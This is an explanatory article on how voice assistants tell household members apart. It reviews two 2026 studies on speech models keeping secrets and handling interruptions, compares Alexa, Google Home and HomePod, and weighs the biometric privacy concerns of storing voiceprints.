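Some assistants send the recording directly to a speech language model, which processes audio without first converting it to text. In principle, the model could identify the speaker from the audio, so the builder wouldn't need a separate identification step. Two studies from 2026 suggest that relying on the model for this is risky.

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on whether they keep one user's secrets from another. The benchmark has 7,107 items, with about 33 hours of synthetic speech in English and Chinese. In a typical dialogue, one person tells the assistant something secret and asks for confidentiality, and then either the same person or someone else asks about the secret.

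The easiest level tests a plain order to tell nobody, which doesn't require the model to recognise anyone. At the next level, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", so the model should answer the owner and refuse everyone else. At the hardest level, nobody asks for secrecy, and the model has to work out that a remark about medical results is private. A model that always answers, or always refuses, would score about 50% on these two harder levels. These are some of the English results:

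| Model | Asked to keep it between them | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading text with speaker labels | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, listening | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, listening | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio, listening | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Kimi-Audio after extra training, listening | 83.9% | 77.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 22 to 30 points higher when it read the dialogue with speaker labels than when it listened. Mishearing the words can't explain much of that gap, because the same model answered 97% of questions correctly in spoken dialogues between two people with no secrets. It had the common sense it needed, but it often failed to connect a voice with what that speaker had said earlier. This seems to contradict their claim at one point that the main barrier is common sense, not voice processing.

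When the researchers gave the second person a voice similar to the owner's, accuracy fell by 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 6 for the trained Kimi-Audio. Recordings of 18 volunteers gave broadly similar results to the synthetic speech. The test measures disclosure rather than drift, and the models are no longer current. But an assistant also has to connect each voice with that speaker's earlier remarks to avoid giving Ana an answer meant for Ben.

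*Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a second person interrupts. In its example, one person asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and another says, "No, let's just get the usual." An assistant that mistakes the two speakers for one will take this as a change of mind. It may then look up the first person's usual order, although the second person asked for the usual.

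The researchers scored models on 2,000 synthetic interruptions. A response was correct if it took account of an interruption that helped the user, or ignored one that didn't. Five existing models, including ChatGPT-4o-audio, responded correctly in 19% to 24% of cases. Nobody had told them this rule, so these scores alone don't prove that the models missed the second voice. The researchers then told one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, that several people were in the room and whether to heed or ignore the second speaker. Its score rose only from 24% to 37%, and its answers became slightly less helpful.

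Training the same model on interruptions raised its score to 83%, but at first it was reacting to phrases like "No, let's" rather than to the change of voice. When a single voice spoke the same words, a version trained on both interruptions and ordinary requests still responded 67% of the time as if someone had interrupted. Adding single-voice versions of the interruptions to the training data cut that rate to 16%. On 100 real recordings, the final model scored 60%, compared with 17% before training.

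A builder can use this method by playing the assistant the same words twice, once in a single voice and once split between two. If the response and the saved memories are identical, the assistant isn't using the change of speaker. Until a model passes this test, it is safer to split each recording by speaker, identify each voice separately and give the model the speakers' names as text.

Wang and colleagues object that separate voice checks either require everyone to register in advance or isolate users' histories so strictly that people can't share anything. But VoxPolyMem recognises returning voices without registration, and a small shared store can hold the facts that everyone needs.

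### Other ways to tell who is asking

Voice is convenient because people are already speaking, but other methods fail in different circumstances:

| Method | What it shows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Whose account is open | Several people use one login, and nobody logs in to ask about pasta |
| Profile switch | Who was chosen last | The next person forgets to switch |
| Face | Who is in view | The speaker may be off camera, or behind someone else |
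| Nearby phone | Whose phone is in the room | Several phones may be there, and young children may not have one |
| Asking | Who the speaker claims to be | It interrupts, and people can lie |

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If Ana and Cleo sound alike but only Ana's phone is at home, the assistant can use that to settle a doubtful voice match. It shouldn't use it to overrule a clear match for Cleo, because Ana may have gone out without her phone.

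When the assistant still can't tell who is speaking, it should give a neutral answer that uses the question and shared household facts but nobody's personal profile. For "What should I cook on Saturday?", it could offer one dish with meat and one without. If Ana is asking, this is less helpful than suggesting an aubergine curry but better than suggesting a ribeye.

Some requests have no useful neutral answer. If someone says "Set the bedroom to my usual temperature", the assistant should ask who is speaking. If someone asks about painkillers, it should ask whether they take other medicines. It shouldn't read out the medicines it has stored, because that could reveal one person's medicines to another.

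For Ana's flat, the rules could look like this:

| Certainty about the speaker | Use the personal profile? | Save personal details? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | Yes, for low-stakes requests, and say the person's name | Hold them until someone confirms |
| Low | No; give a neutral answer or ask | No |

Addressing the user by name lets people catch a mistake. If the assistant replies, "Ana, how about an aubergine curry?", Cleo knows it has mistaken her for Ana. Asking who is speaking every time would remove most doubt but soon become annoying, so the assistant should ask only when its answer depends on the person.

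### What Alexa, Google Home and HomePod do

Amazon, Google and Apple all offer household voice recognition, and all three let some requests through when they don't recognise the speaker.

According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a voice ID lets Alexa recognise a person and personalise the response. Amazon builds a model of the person's voice from recordings and updates it over time. Alexa+, the current version, uses voice ID to choose music based on the speaker's taste instead of on "music your household has been playing collectively". Amazon's wording suggests that someone without a voice ID gets recommendations based on the household's pooled history.

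A failed match can also remove a safeguard. Amazon warns that parental controls won't apply if a parent relies on voice ID and Alexa doesn't recognise the child. This is why an unknown speaker shouldn't automatically get an adult's settings. Parents can avoid the problem by switching the device to its children's mode, which applies to everyone.

In Gemini for Home, guests and people without Voice Match hear music from the default service of whoever set it up first, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*. Even a recognised user who hasn't linked a music service may get someone else's. The older Google Assistant is stricter about personal results such as calendar entries. Google says it treats anyone whose voice doesn't match as a guest and gives them no personal results. But if nobody has turned on Voice Match, anyone can get these results, according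 to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*.

On a HomePod, Siri can recognise up to six people. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* says Siri may ask who is speaking, and people can correct it with "No, this is" and their name. Guests hear music from the primary user's account, but their choices don't affect that user's taste profile. Apple therefore lets an unknown person read from a profile without writing to it. A stricter threshold for saving to a profile than for reading from it makes the same distinction.

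The companies also offer extra checks for consequential actions. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* describes a setting that accepts orders only from recognised voices, although the setting doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books. For some requests, a HomePod sends a notification to the user's iPhone and waits for approval there.

These help pages give no error rates. They deal mainly with music, calendars, messages and purchases, so they don't settle whether a preference mentioned in conversation stays with the person who mentioned it. For example, Amazon says Alexa may remember that someone likes Thai food and use that to recommend restaurants. Amazon links requests to the account but doesn't specify whether such a preference is also tied to one voice. It warns that anyone using the device may be able to access notes people ask Alexa+ to remember.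 Someone judging one of these products should run the swap test twice, once with enrolled voices and once with a guest.

### The biometric objection

Better identification usually means storing more biometric data, which is a serious objection to voice recognition in a home. If a voiceprint is stolen, the user can't replace it the way they could a password. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* itself warns that voiceprints linked to profiles could enable unwanted tracking, and calls for informed consent, restricted access, limited retention and ways to correct or delete the data.

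The accuracy figures strengthen the objection. VoxPolyMem's gains on real recordings came from adapting voiceprints as people spoke and comparing them again after each session, which requires the system to keep processing people's voices long after they first speak. VoxPolyMem and the Adaptive Friend Agent also create an ID for any unfamiliar voice, so they would store a voiceprint for Cleo's sister, a dinner guest, without her consent.

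One option is to store voiceprints only in the home. Google's older guidance describes a partial version of this. The user's devices store the voice model and send it to Google for each comparison, and Google then deletes its copy. This limits what Google keeps, but the voice data still leaves the home.

Another reply is to delete voice data sooner. Amazon keeps its voice models in the cloud and deletes them if it hasn't recognised the voice for 18 months, so it can keep a flatmate's voice model long after they move out. But if a user chooses not to save any voice recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on the account and the feature stops working.

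The most convincing reply is that an assistant can avoid drift without recognising everyone. It can enrol only people who agree, compare an unknown voice with their voiceprints, and immediately discard the unknown voice's embedding. Cleo's sister then gets neutral answers, and the assistant keeps no voiceprint of her. Anyone who doesn't want to enrol can give their name or use their phone when they want a personal answer. Unlike VoxPolyMem, this assistant can't recognise people who never registered, but a household has few regular users and can ask each of them once to enrol.
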